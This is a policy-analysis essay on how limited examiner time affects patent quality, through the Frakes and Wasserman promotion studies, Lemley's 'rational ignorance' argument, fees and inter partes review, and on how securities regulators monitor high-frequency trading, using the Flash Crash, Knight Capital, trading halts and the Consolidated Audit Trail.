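Examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures and fairly clear rules for judging them. Deciding whether a secondary patent claim is obvious, such as one for a slow-release version of a known drug, takes a wider search and more judgement. If time is the problem, an examiner's promotion should therefore harm the examination of secondary patents more than that of patents on active ingredients.

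The results fit this prediction. In the year after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, from an average of 86 percent. The share for ingredient patents fell by 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 162. The decline did not begin before the promotion, so the examiners' own office was probably not promoting people whose standards were already slipping.

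Two further comparisons suggest that time is the cause. The effect was weaker when the American examiner might already have had the European office's search report, which would have saved some work. And after the American office gave all examiners two more hours per application in 2010, European approval of their secondary patents rose. That reform didn't change anyone's grade or supervision, so it is better evidence against the objection about slacking than the promotions are.

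Patent quality recovered within about a year of a promotion, although the examiner's hours remained at the lower level. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn to work faster until another promotion cuts their hours again. If so, a permanent increase in hours might improve patents by less than the sharp drop in quality after a promotion implies.

By one estimate, giving examiners 50 percent more time on each of about 23,400 secondary drug applications a year would cost roughly $20 million, or about $850 per application, and save $32.2 million in litigation costs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the savings runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so savings on litigation alone might not cover the cost.

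Earlier competition from generics would be worth much more. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that patent protection would end about 52 days sooner for the average new drug, or 16.9 years across the 119 drugs approved in a typical year. They put the benefit to buyers at $3.9 billion in today's money, most of which would come out of drug companies' revenue. The gain to society from more people using the drugs would be about $90 million, more than four times the cost. But lower revenue could discourage companies from developing new drugs, and economists disagree about how strong that effect is.

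### Lemley's case for cheap examination

*Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001) is the best-known defence of short reviews. Lemley, a critic of the Patent Office, thought examiners had "astonishingly little time", an average of 18 hours per application, and strong incentives to grant patents. But he argued that most of any extra time would be wasted, because so few patents ever matter.

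He estimated that at most about 2 percent of patents end up in a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2 percent reach trial. Around 5 percent are either litigated or earn royalties. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse by not paying renewal fees. Companies also obtain patents to impress investors or to deter rivals from suing them, and many inventions never find a market.

If the office spent another 18 hours on every patent and only 5 percent were ever litigated or licensed, it would spend 360 extra hours for each of those, and 900 for each one that reached a lawsuit. Lawyers and technical experts may spend hundreds or thousands of hours on a patent's validity in court, but only when somebody cares about the answer. Lemley called the office "rationally ignorant", a term economists use when finding something out would cost more than the knowledge is worth.

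His 5 percent was an educated guess, and he said he was troubled by having to rely on it. The argument also depends on courts catching the bad patents that matter, but rivals may have little reason to challenge them in court. A company that gets a patent struck down pays its own lawyers, while all its competitors benefit. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges described a "grave imbalance of incentives" between patent owners and challengers, as quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004). A small firm may instead pay for a licence or abandon a product, and neither shows up in a count of lawsuits.

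Duffy (2019) compares rational ignorance with reasoned decision-making, a general aspiration of administrative law, and traces a long trend towards a more knowledgeable and powerful Patent Office. A manager with a backlog could easily have found Lemley's conclusion convenient, though Lemley did not defend weak patents.

### What doubling the hours would cost

In a direct reply to Lemley, Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, used their promotion data to estimate figures that he had been forced to assume. They found that doubling examination time would lead to about 80,000 fewer patents a year and 2,436 fewer pairings of a patent with a lawsuit. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* gives the breakdown:

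| Yearly effect of doubling examination time | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extra cost to the Patent Office | $660 million |
| Savings on federal lawsuits | $491 million |
| Savings on challenges at the office's appeal board | $112 million |
| Savings on correspondence between examiners and applicants | $301 million |

The savings total $904 million, well above the cost. Without the savings on correspondence, the total is $603 million, which is less than the cost. By Frakes and Wasserman's figures, about a fifth of the correspondence savings would be enough to break even.

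Those savings rest on an estimate that doubling the time would remove 0.56 office actions per application. A careful first action may well prevent a second, but an examiner with more time might also find more to object to. IPWatchdog notes that Frakes and Wasserman themselves heavily discounted this part of the calculation. The savings at the appeal board also look generous. They depend on preventing 272 of the roughly 378 challenges that a year's applications would otherwise lead to, a cut of 72 percent, while the predicted cut in patents that reach court is 44 percent.

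Invalid patents raise prices and lead competitors to abandon research, but the calculation leaves out both effects. Lemley's comparison of legal and administrative costs also left out much of this harm. Including these harms would strengthen the case for giving examiners more time, though nobody has measured them well.

Jotwell's reviewer asks whether the office could find enough good recruits, and whether the $660 million cost estimate is too low given a patent budget of nearly $3 billion. The reviewer also points out that a modest increase in hours is easier to justify than doubling them, which seems right. Frakes and Wasserman make a good case that some extra time would pay for itself, but doubling the hours is close to break-even on legal costs alone.

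In a summary of their findings, Frakes and Wasserman also suggested shrinking the 10 to 15 percent cut in hours that comes with each promotion, or phasing it in over a year. Either change would give newly promoted examiners time to adjust and would cost less than adding hours for everyone.

### Are there too many bad patents?

Some patent lawyers reject the premise of this debate. Gene Quinn, the founder of IPWatchdog, says it is irrational to expect perfection from a process that costs an applicant $10,000 to $20,000, when a challenger may spend $1 million or more attacking the resulting patent. He thinks doubling the amount of examination would not help a patent survive such an attack. He also doubts that examiners can find the best prior art, however long they search.

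Quinn asks in IPWatchdog whose standard makes a patent bad. The Supreme Court has changed the rules on which inventions are eligible for patents, so an examiner can correctly grant a patent that a court later strikes down. The appeal board and the courts have also interpreted claims differently. Quinn fears that talk of bad patents weakens American patent protection and pushes investment towards Europe and China.

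The available statistics don't show how many patents are bad. In research Lemley cites, courts invalidated 46 percent of the patents in cases that reached a final judgment on validity, but parties tend to settle when the answer is clear, so those cases aren't representative. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, describe estimates of the grant rate ranging from 97 percent to below 50 percent, partly because researchers count repeat applications differently. The grant rate also shows little about how much examiners made applicants give up, since most patents issue only after changes to the claims.

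Quinn's objections matter less for the promotion studies, which don't require a total. Those studies show that the same examiners grant more patents, of lower average quality, when they have less time. Quinn said he had "no problem giving patent examiners more time", although he worried that the office already struggles to hire and keep good people.

### Repeat applications and fees

An examiner in the United States can never finally reject a determined applicant. After a "final" rejection, the applicant can pay to continue the examination or file a related application and start again. Lemley cites research showing that such filings made up 28.4 percent of all applications in the 1990s. In 2007 the patent office said these filings made up more than 40 percent of its backlog and were having a "crippling effect" on its work.

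Refiling can be legitimate, for example when an applicant needs another round to settle the wording of a claim. But an applicant may refile the same invention after a refusal, while a grant usually ends the matter, so an examiner under pressure to close cases has a reason to grant the patent.

The office's fees also give it a financial reason to grant patents. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) reports that in 2016 examining an application cost the office about $4,200 on average, but a large company paid only $1,600 for it. If the office granted the patent, the company paid another $1,510, and then up to $12,600 in renewal fees over the next eleven and a half years. The office therefore lost about $2,600 on a refusal but could more than recover that amount on a grant. Small businesses paid half these fees, and the smallest applicants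 paid a quarter.

In *Promoting the Useful Arts*, Wasserman (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that she knew of no other federal agency that, like the Patent Office, collects an extra fee when it approves an application. She noted that the FDA does not collect one when it approves a drug.

She and Frakes tested whether the incentive affected decisions, using about 4.7 million applications over some twenty years. Because the quality of applications might also have differed between good and bad financial years, they compared applicants who would bring in more money with applicants who would bring in less. When the office was short of funds, grant rates rose more for large companies and for technologies whose owners usually pay to renew. Changes in the general quality of applications wouldn't normally produce that pattern.

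One proposed remedy is to charge the full cost of examination at the start, abolish the fee for issuing a patent and limit repeat applications. The office would then have the money for each review whether or not it granted a patent. However, inventors would pay more before they knew whether they would get a patent. If small inventors kept their discounts, someone else would have to cover the difference.

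### The backlog and AI search

By early 2025, more than 800,000 applications were waiting for a first examination. Frakes and Wasserman used a figure of about 430,000 completed applications a year, and at that rate the backlog would take roughly 22 months to clear. A federal hiring freeze that January made it harder to add examiners. By the autumn the backlog had fallen below 800,000, but it was still far too large for the office to give every application more time without more staff.

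The office hopes that AI can save its examiners time. Examiners already had a tool that looks for documents similar to an application. In October 2025 the office began a pilot in which applicants could pay for an automated search before an examiner opened the file. The software produces a ranked list of up to ten documents, and the applicant can narrow the claims or withdraw the application after seeing the list.

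This could help, particularly if it persuades applicants to drop hopeless claims early. The drug study gives some indirect support, as a promotion did less damage when a European search report might have been available. But the examiner still has to read the documents found and decide whether combining them would have been obvious, and a better search may produce more to read. Any benefit also depends on what the office does with the time saved. If it shortens the allotment, examiners will clear more applications without looking at each more closely.

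The office may not learn much about this from the pilot, because applicants choose whether to join. Jotwell had criticised earlier pilots for the same weakness and suggested choosing participants at random from the volunteers. The office could then compare similar applications with and without the search, at almost no extra cost.

### Paying to go first

Examiners already triage applications informally. In research that Frakes and Wasserman summarise, Zhen Lei and Brian Wright found that American examiners had identified more of the relevant prior art for patents that the European office later rejected. Examiners seem to search harder when an application looks weak. Yet the US patent office had granted all of these patents, so examiners who had doubts either couldn't or didn't reject them.

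Formal triage depends on money. Track One, a programme dating from the 2011 patent reform, lets applicants pay for faster examination. In 2025 the fee for a large company was about $4,500 on top of the ordinary fees, and the office aimed for a final decision within about a year. That July the office raised the limit on these requests from 15,000 to 20,000 a year.

Track One moves an application up the queue without giving examiners more hours to review it. With 800,000 applications waiting and 430,000 completed a year, the average wait is 22.3 months. If 20,000 of those completed each year hardly wait, the average for the other 410,000 rises to 23.4 months. That extra month or so is worth accepting if the fast applications come from start-ups that need a patent to raise money.

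*What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) reports that companies frequently chose Track One for drug applications that later ended up in court. About 90 percent of the litigated patents were secondary ones. Their owners were more likely to fight a rejection than to amend their claims, which suggests they knew from the start that the patents would be valuable.

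This weakens Lemley's argument. He was right that the office can't afford to examine every application as if it were headed for court, but some applicants reveal early which ones may end up there. When an applicant requests Track One, the office could assign more hours, paid for by the fee, and still put the application first. The $660 million estimate for 19 extra hours on 430,000 applications works out to $81 an hour, so $4,500 would pay for about 55 hours. Some companies would avoid the fast track to escape closer examination, so the office would also need other signals, such as a large family of related patents around one drug.

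### A second look at granted patents

Since 2012 a company has been able to ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a panel of specialist judges within the patent office, to cancel a patent that the office should never have granted. In the most common procedure, inter partes review, the challenger uses earlier patents and publications to argue that the invention was obvious or not new. If the board accepts the case, it normally has a year to decide. Most challengers are companies that the patent's owner has sued or may sue.

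This is close to the system Lemley wanted, which reserves careful scrutiny for the few patents that somebody cares about. By Frakes and Wasserman's figures, fewer than one in a thousand applications leads to a full challenge. In fiscal 2024 the board accepted about two-thirds of the petitions it considered, and most of its final decisions cancelled at least some of the disputed claims. That success rate supports the view that the office grants bad patents, though challengers pick the ones they think they can defeat.

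Reviewing a patent a second time costs far more than examining it the first time. Frakes and Wasserman's savings estimates imply that each full challenge costs about $450,000. Many small companies can't afford that, so a weak patent may still frighten them even though a review would cancel it. The board also replaces only some litigation. In the drug study, about 18 percent of disputes in federal court also went to the board, and judges often paused the lawsuit until it decided.

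Patent owners have long complained that the board is too eager to hear cases. Quinn argued that the same judges decided whether to hear a case and then ruled on it, and that a shortage of work led them to accept too many. In October 2025 the office's new director, John Squires, took over the decision on which cases to hear. This separates the two roles, but it leaves one official to choose cases for a board that had been receiving more than a thousand petitions a year.

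The office had already begun to narrow access. In June 2025 it started refusing some challenges because the patent had been in force for so long that its owner had "settled expectations". Rules it proposed in October would go further, for instance by barring a review if another tribunal had already upheld the claim. They would also require challengers to agree not to argue novelty or obviousness in court.

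Limits on repeated challenges can save judges' time and spare owners from having to keep defending the same patent. A patent's age is a poorer reason to refuse a review. Lemley noted that lawsuits usually come some years after a patent issues, so an age limit can block a review at about the time the patent starts to matter. A company accused of infringing an older patent may then have to fight in federal court, where the median cost of a case through trial and appeal was already $1.5 million for each side in 1999.

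## Securities regulators and high-frequency trading

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, contracts whose value depends on the later price of something else. Neither agency approves trades in advance, so officials can only review them afterwards. A drug or patent application can wait months or years for a decision, but an order to buy shares usually trades within a fraction of a second if someone is willing to sell.

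High-frequency trading firms use computers to send, change and cancel orders in thousandths or millionths of a second. Many of these firms are intermediaries that buy from one investor, sell to another moments later, earn a tiny margin on each share and try to end the day holding almost nothing. They rent space for their machines inside the exchanges' data centres to shorten the time their signals take to travel. A signal moving at the speed of light takes about four thousandths of a second to get from Chicago to New York, while a person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a flash.

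No official could check orders at the speed of high-frequency trading, and there are far too many to read. The 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of US share and options orders, allowed for more than 58 billion new records a day, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), and actual volumes have been much higher. Someone who read one record a second would finish 28,800 in an eight-hour day, so reading 58 billion in a day would take about two million people.

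Reading orders one by one would also miss most manipulation. An order to sell 500 shares looks the same whether the trader wants to sell or plans to cancel it once it has scared others into lowering their prices. Only the pattern across many orders, often on several exchanges, reveals the manipulation. Regulators therefore write limits in advance for computers to enforce, and investigate afterwards. They delegate much of the daily policing to the exchanges and to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body.

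### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash showed how much could happen before officials had time to act. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini trades electronically in Chicago, and one contract was worth about $50,000. The times below are Eastern, and most of the details come from the two agencies' joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

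| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders and others buy the contracts. Some buyers sell shares at the same time, which spreads the pressure to the stock market |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders start selling too, and the E-mini falls about 3 percent in four minutes |
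| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' waiting orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level that morning. The exchange's computers stop E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 securities, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level |
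| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it started |

The fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next, and if volume rose to 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000. The joint report described high-frequency traders passing contracts back and forth like a "hot potato", which raised the volume without bringing in investors who wanted to hold them. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. The same fund company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000.

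Most shares fell roughly in line with the index. About 86 percent of securities had lows that day less than 10 percent below their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Some of the rest traded at a penny. Market makers (firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell) had often left only "stub quotes", offers so far from the going price that nobody expected them to trade. When better offers disappeared, computers matched investors' orders with these quotes.

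### Five months to explain half an hour

The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted 36 minutes from the start of the sale to the recovery. According to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, staff at the SEC and CFTC published a preliminary report twelve days after the crash and a final one on 30 September, 147 days after it. An advisory committee's recommendations followed in February 2011.

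Much of the delay came from gathering and matching records. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that the SEC had examined data on over 19 billion shares, and the best prices on each exchange for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. Trading took microseconds, but the staff wrote that data collection was "neither standardized nor fully automated". Their 151-page preliminary report offered six working hypotheses, and Euromoney did not find it very illuminating. More investigators could have checked more files at once, but they would still have needed records that could be matched. For at least the first few weeks, the state of the data probably limited the investigation more than the number of staff did.

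The cause remained in dispute despite good records. Nanex, a market data company, denied that the fund's program was to blame, saying the program never used market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the fund's sell orders were market orders. The same study suggests that the usual link between the E-mini and a large fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found warning signs hours earlier in the balance of buying and selling.

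Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They identified high-frequency traders by their behaviour on the first three days, then measured how their holdings moved with prices second by second. The pattern didn't change when prices collapsed. These traders and the slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, about a twelfth of what the fund wanted to sell, and they had no duty to keep buying. High-frequency traders probably did not start the crash, but a market that depends on them can run out of buyers even when they behave normally.

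The futures market also came close to failing. When prices reached their lowest point, less than 1 percent of the morning's buy orders remained. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, nevertheless called the fall in futures "orderly and rather consistent", and the E-mini did avoid the absurd prices seen in some shares.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with "spoofing", or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push the price down. He pleaded guilty in 2016. An S&P Global commentary argued that his $170 million to $200 million of orders were too small beside the fund's $4.1 billion sale to have caused the crash, and compared him to a looter in a blackout. That comparison understates his effect a little, since prosecutors said his orders at times made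 up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. But he switched his program off minutes before the steepest fall, so it is more likely that he weakened the market than that he caused the crash.

The Sarao case also shows that good data can leave out the evidence an investigator needs. A file of completed trades, like the one Kirilenko and colleagues used, doesn't include cancelled orders, which contain the evidence of spoofing, so an investigator has to suspect spoofing before searching for it.

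### Trading pauses and price bands

Regulators adopted several measures after the crash. Some stop trades automatically, and others help investigators look back.

| Measure | Began | What it does to human attention | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pauses | June 2010 | Give traders five minutes to study a sudden price move | Exchanges and brokers pay through their own systems |
| Price bands | April 2013 | Replace many decisions about which trades to cancel | Same |
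| Broker risk checks (Rule 15c3-5) | July 2011 | Replace a person's check of each order | Brokers pay |
| MIDAS | January 2013 | Helps SEC analysts choose what to study | Reportedly about $2.5 million a year at the start |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Brokers began reporting in 2020; complete in July 2024 | Replaces requests to many firms for their records | $147.0 million budget for 2026 |

The first pauses applied to shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, all exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes. The rule came about five weeks after the crash, which was quick by the standards of financial regulation. But a single mistaken trade could set off a pause, which began only after that trade had gone through.

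A system called Limit Up–Limit Down uses price bands to prevent bad trades. Computers calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of that average, or between $38 and $42 if the average is $40. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies' shares and near the close.

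In 2010, exchange officials had to decide which trades to undo. They cancelled those at least 60 percent away from the earlier price, so an investor who sold at a loss of 59 percent got no relief. The bands prevent most of those trades, which leaves officials far fewer such decisions to make after a crash. But officials now have to choose good limits in advance, and a poor choice affects thousands of securities before anyone can correct it.

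### When the stops made things worse

On Monday 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, American share prices dropped as soon as trading opened, and the S&P 500 was soon down about 5 percent. The price-band system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26 percent at its worst, several times as much as the index.

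Normally, traders keep a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares hadn't opened or were paused, so traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase of it. Some withdrew, and the fund's price fell further until it reached the limit of its own price band and trading paused. When trading resumed at a very low price, the new band was set around that price, so the recovery could trigger another pause.

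The New York Stock Exchange had waived its usual duty to publish likely opening prices, to open shares faster on a volatile day. This left traders elsewhere with even less information about what the funds' holdings were worth. The exchanges later scrapped that waiver and changed how paused securities reopen, so that a large imbalance of orders leads to a longer auction and a wider price range.

The 2010 crash had raised similar doubts. The New York exchange had slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. According to the preliminary report, some thought this made the fall worse by sending orders to places with fewer buyers, while others thought it gave buyers time to arrive. The pause in Chicago was much easier to judge because the E-mini traded on a single exchange, so everyone stopped at once. The price recovered when trading resumed. The pause lasted five seconds, which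 was long enough for other computers to place orders but too short for people to think.

### The market-wide halts of March 2020

The pandemic tested trading halts that cover the whole market. Under rules in force since 2013, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. The exchanges also had market-wide halts in 2010, but the thresholds were too high for the Flash Crash to trigger them.

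| Date in March 2020 | Time of 7 percent halt | S&P 500 change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

None of these days reached the second threshold, and fund prices were far less chaotic than in 2015. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. Its members were reviewing a system they helped run, but the record mostly supports their conclusion. Because trading in every share stopped at once and for the same length of time, traders did not have to price a fund while only some of its holdings were frozen. The halts also gave people 15 minutes to read the news, call clients and check their limits.

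The halts could not change the bad news, and prices kept falling after three of the four. They fell another five percentage points after the halt on 16 March. The argument for halts is that they make a fall more orderly, but this is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without one.

A badly placed threshold can speed up a fall if investors rush to sell before the market closes. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading across the market for 15 minutes at 5 percent and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, once after less than half an hour, and the regulator then suspended the rule. The thresholds were so close together that the first halt mostly prompted investors to sell before the second. The American thresholds are six or seven points apart, which may be why the same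 thing didn't happen in March 2020.

### Risk checks at brokers and Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to run automatic checks on every order they send, or let a customer send, before it reaches an exchange. The software must reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control the checks itself and review them each year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule ended "naked access", in which some brokers let fast traders send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks.

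In its simplest form, the capital check adds the value of a new order to the firm's existing position and rejects the order if the total exceeds a limit. A computer can do that in millionths of a second, but people still have to set the limit and connect the check to every system that can trade.

Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock brokers, installed new software on seven of eight servers. A technician had missed the eighth, where the new orders triggered old code. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year.

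The SEC found that the account collecting these trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but nobody acted on them because Knight didn't treat those messages as alerts. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the losses grow faster.

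The SEC's market access rule was sound, since a functioning check of orders against a capital limit would have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss. But Knight had not complied with the rule, and the SEC found the fault only after it had ruined the firm. In October 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule. An examiner might have found the fault in an afternoon by asking Knight to show that its system blocked an order over the limit, but only if the examiner had chosen to visit Knight before the other brokers.

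The other safeguards did little. Single-stock pauses did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, and they were designed to respond to unusual prices, so they could not halt all trading by a firm that was buying and selling 154 stocks at once. Exchanges have since offered "kill switches" that block all of a firm's orders when its trading passes a set limit.

### MIDAS and the Consolidated Audit Trail

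The SEC also needed better records for investigations. In January 2013 it began using the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which collects the price feeds that exchanges sell to traders. At first it collected about a billion records a day, timestamped to the microsecond. Analysts can use it to study cancelled orders or replay a few seconds of trading without asking each exchange for files.

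MIDAS was cheap, at about $2.5 million a year, because it used data that already existed. It doesn't show who placed an order, so analysts can use it to find suspicious patterns but not to identify the traders behind them. Analysts also still have to interpret the data to explain a complicated trading day. SEC staff took four months to publish their account of 24 August 2015, almost as long as the Flash Crash report had taken. The data was much easier to obtain by then, which suggests that the staff spent the time on analysis or had less reason to hurry.

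The Consolidated Audit Trail provides the missing link between orders and traders. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it. It tracks each order for shares or options from the customer's instruction through any changes and routing to its cancellation or execution. Before it existed, investigators had to combine records from different systems that often lacked a common key, which was slow and error-prone. Brokers still had to answer separate requests for customer information in a format called "electronic blue sheets".

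Brokers send their records by the next morning, and regulators get the fully corrected version several days later, so the audit trail can help them investigate a crash but not stop one. Imprecise clocks also limit its usefulness. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), a rule the SEC proposed in November would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two firms' clocks could both comply and still differ by a tenth of a second, so their records could show orders in the wrong sequence. A high-frequency trader can respond to an order many times in that interval.

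### What the audit trail costs

In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than four times that amount. Some of the increase came from heavier trading, which produced more data to store and process. The later budget figures come from a FINRA fee filing that the SEC (2026) published.

| Budget | Total for the year | Cloud computing and storage |
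|---|---|---|
| First 2025 budget | $248 million | |
| 2025, revised in May | $228.3 million | $159.2 million |
| 2025, revised in November | $187.6 million | $122.1 million |
| 2026, original | $156.4 million | $81.9 million |
| 2026, revised in March | $147.0 million | $77.5 million |

The Consolidated Audit Trail's cloud costs fell by about half, while spending on lawyers rose from $7.4 million to $8.9 million. The SEC had let the trail's operators drop some of the original requirements in September 2025, when its chairman, Paul Atkins, said costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

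The revised 2026 budget would pay for about 420 technical staff at $350,000 each, the full cost that IFP assumed for one such post at the US AI testing centre. These staff could investigate a great deal, but without the database they would spend much of their time assembling records, as the Flash Crash investigators did. It is therefore more useful to compare the full database with a cheaper one than with extra staff. Storing every market maker's quote for years costs money even if no investigator looks at it.

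### The fight over who pays, and over privacy

In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that split the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail database between exchanges and brokers but let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan as arbitrary but left the database running, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explains. The court found that the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges shift their costs, and Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* adds that it also found the SEC's economic analysis out of date.

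In February 2026 the SEC refused to act immediately on Citadel's request to stop the operators from spending fees already collected under the old plan (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). In March it approved a new two-year funding plan, which splits the fee for each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (*SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*).

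The resulting charge for each broker was one ten-thousandth of a cent per share, or a tenth of a cent on a trade of 1,000 shares. It would have been nearly eight times as high if the operators had not planned to use $102.4 million of reserves.

The trade group and Citadel returned to the same court to challenge the new plan. On 28 May 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, filed a brief supporting them. A group of states filed in the case the same day (*ASA v. SEC Amicus Brief* (2026)), as did the main lobby group for brokers and banks, which also backed a request to suspend the plan (SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026)).

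Other opponents object to the database whoever pays for it. In *Davidson v. SEC*, the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA) argues that collecting every American investor's trades without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The NCLA also says that Congress never authorised the system. Security is a more practical concern. The American Securities Association's president called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and a thief who broke into it could learn how millions of people invest.

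The SEC has met much of this objection by removing personal details. It let the database's operators leave out Social Security numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of American individuals in 2025, and in January 2026 it let them delete the older personal data. Investigators can still follow one customer's orders through a coded identifier, but they have to ask brokers who the customer is. This adds work to each inquiry, but only for the small share of customers under suspicion. That seems reasonable in exchange for keeping everyone else's name out of the database.

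On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall reports that the plan would cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. That would be about two-thirds of the revised 2026 budget, but if the saving is measured from the first 2025 budget, the operators have already made a cut of that size. Firms have until 25 January 2027 to comment.

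Public funding has supporters on both sides of the lawsuit. Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and FINRA all told the SEC earlier in 2026 that they favoured it, according to Legis1. They would all stop paying for the CAT, which may explain some of the agreement. Brokers also have a good argument about incentives, because an operator that can pass its costs on to others has little reason to save. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* attributes "insular decision making" and cost overruns to the current structure.

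Public funding of the database at the 2026 level would add roughly 7 percent to the SEC's budget of about $2 billion a year. If Congress required the SEC to pay for the database without increasing its budget, the agency would have to cut elsewhere, possibly by employing fewer of the people who use the data. Atkins said in August that he would consider whether the agency had enough resources to take on the system (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

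### Company filings, which people still read

SEC staff also review the annual reports and other documents in which companies describe their finances. A company publishes its annual report without waiting for approval, and a reviewer may read it weeks or months later. If something is missing or unclear, the reviewer sends a comment letter, and the company normally has ten working days to reply or ask for more time. The SEC later makes the letters and replies public.

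SEC reviewers work in seven offices, each covering a group of industries, and ask the questions an investor might ask, according to PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process*. Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* reports an average of about 1.4 letters per review from 2019 to 2023, and more than 90 percent of reviews ended after one or two. Publishing the letters makes them more useful, because other companies can read them and fix the same problems before a reviewer asks.

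Until 2002 the SEC had wide freedom to decide how often to look at a company. Its staff did not review any annual report that Enron, a large energy company, filed for the years after 1997, and Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress required the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years. The law also tells the agency to consider certain warning signs when choosing whom to review more often:

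- a major correction to past accounts
- an unusually volatile share price
- a very large market value
- a young company whose share price is out of line with its earnings
- operations that matter to a whole sector of the economy

The staff may add other factors, and they keep their exact selection method private so that companies can't predict a review. This approach combines risk-based selection with a minimum level of coverage. If the staff chose by risk alone, a company that looks safe could go unreviewed for a decade, which could help a skilled fraudster avoid detection.

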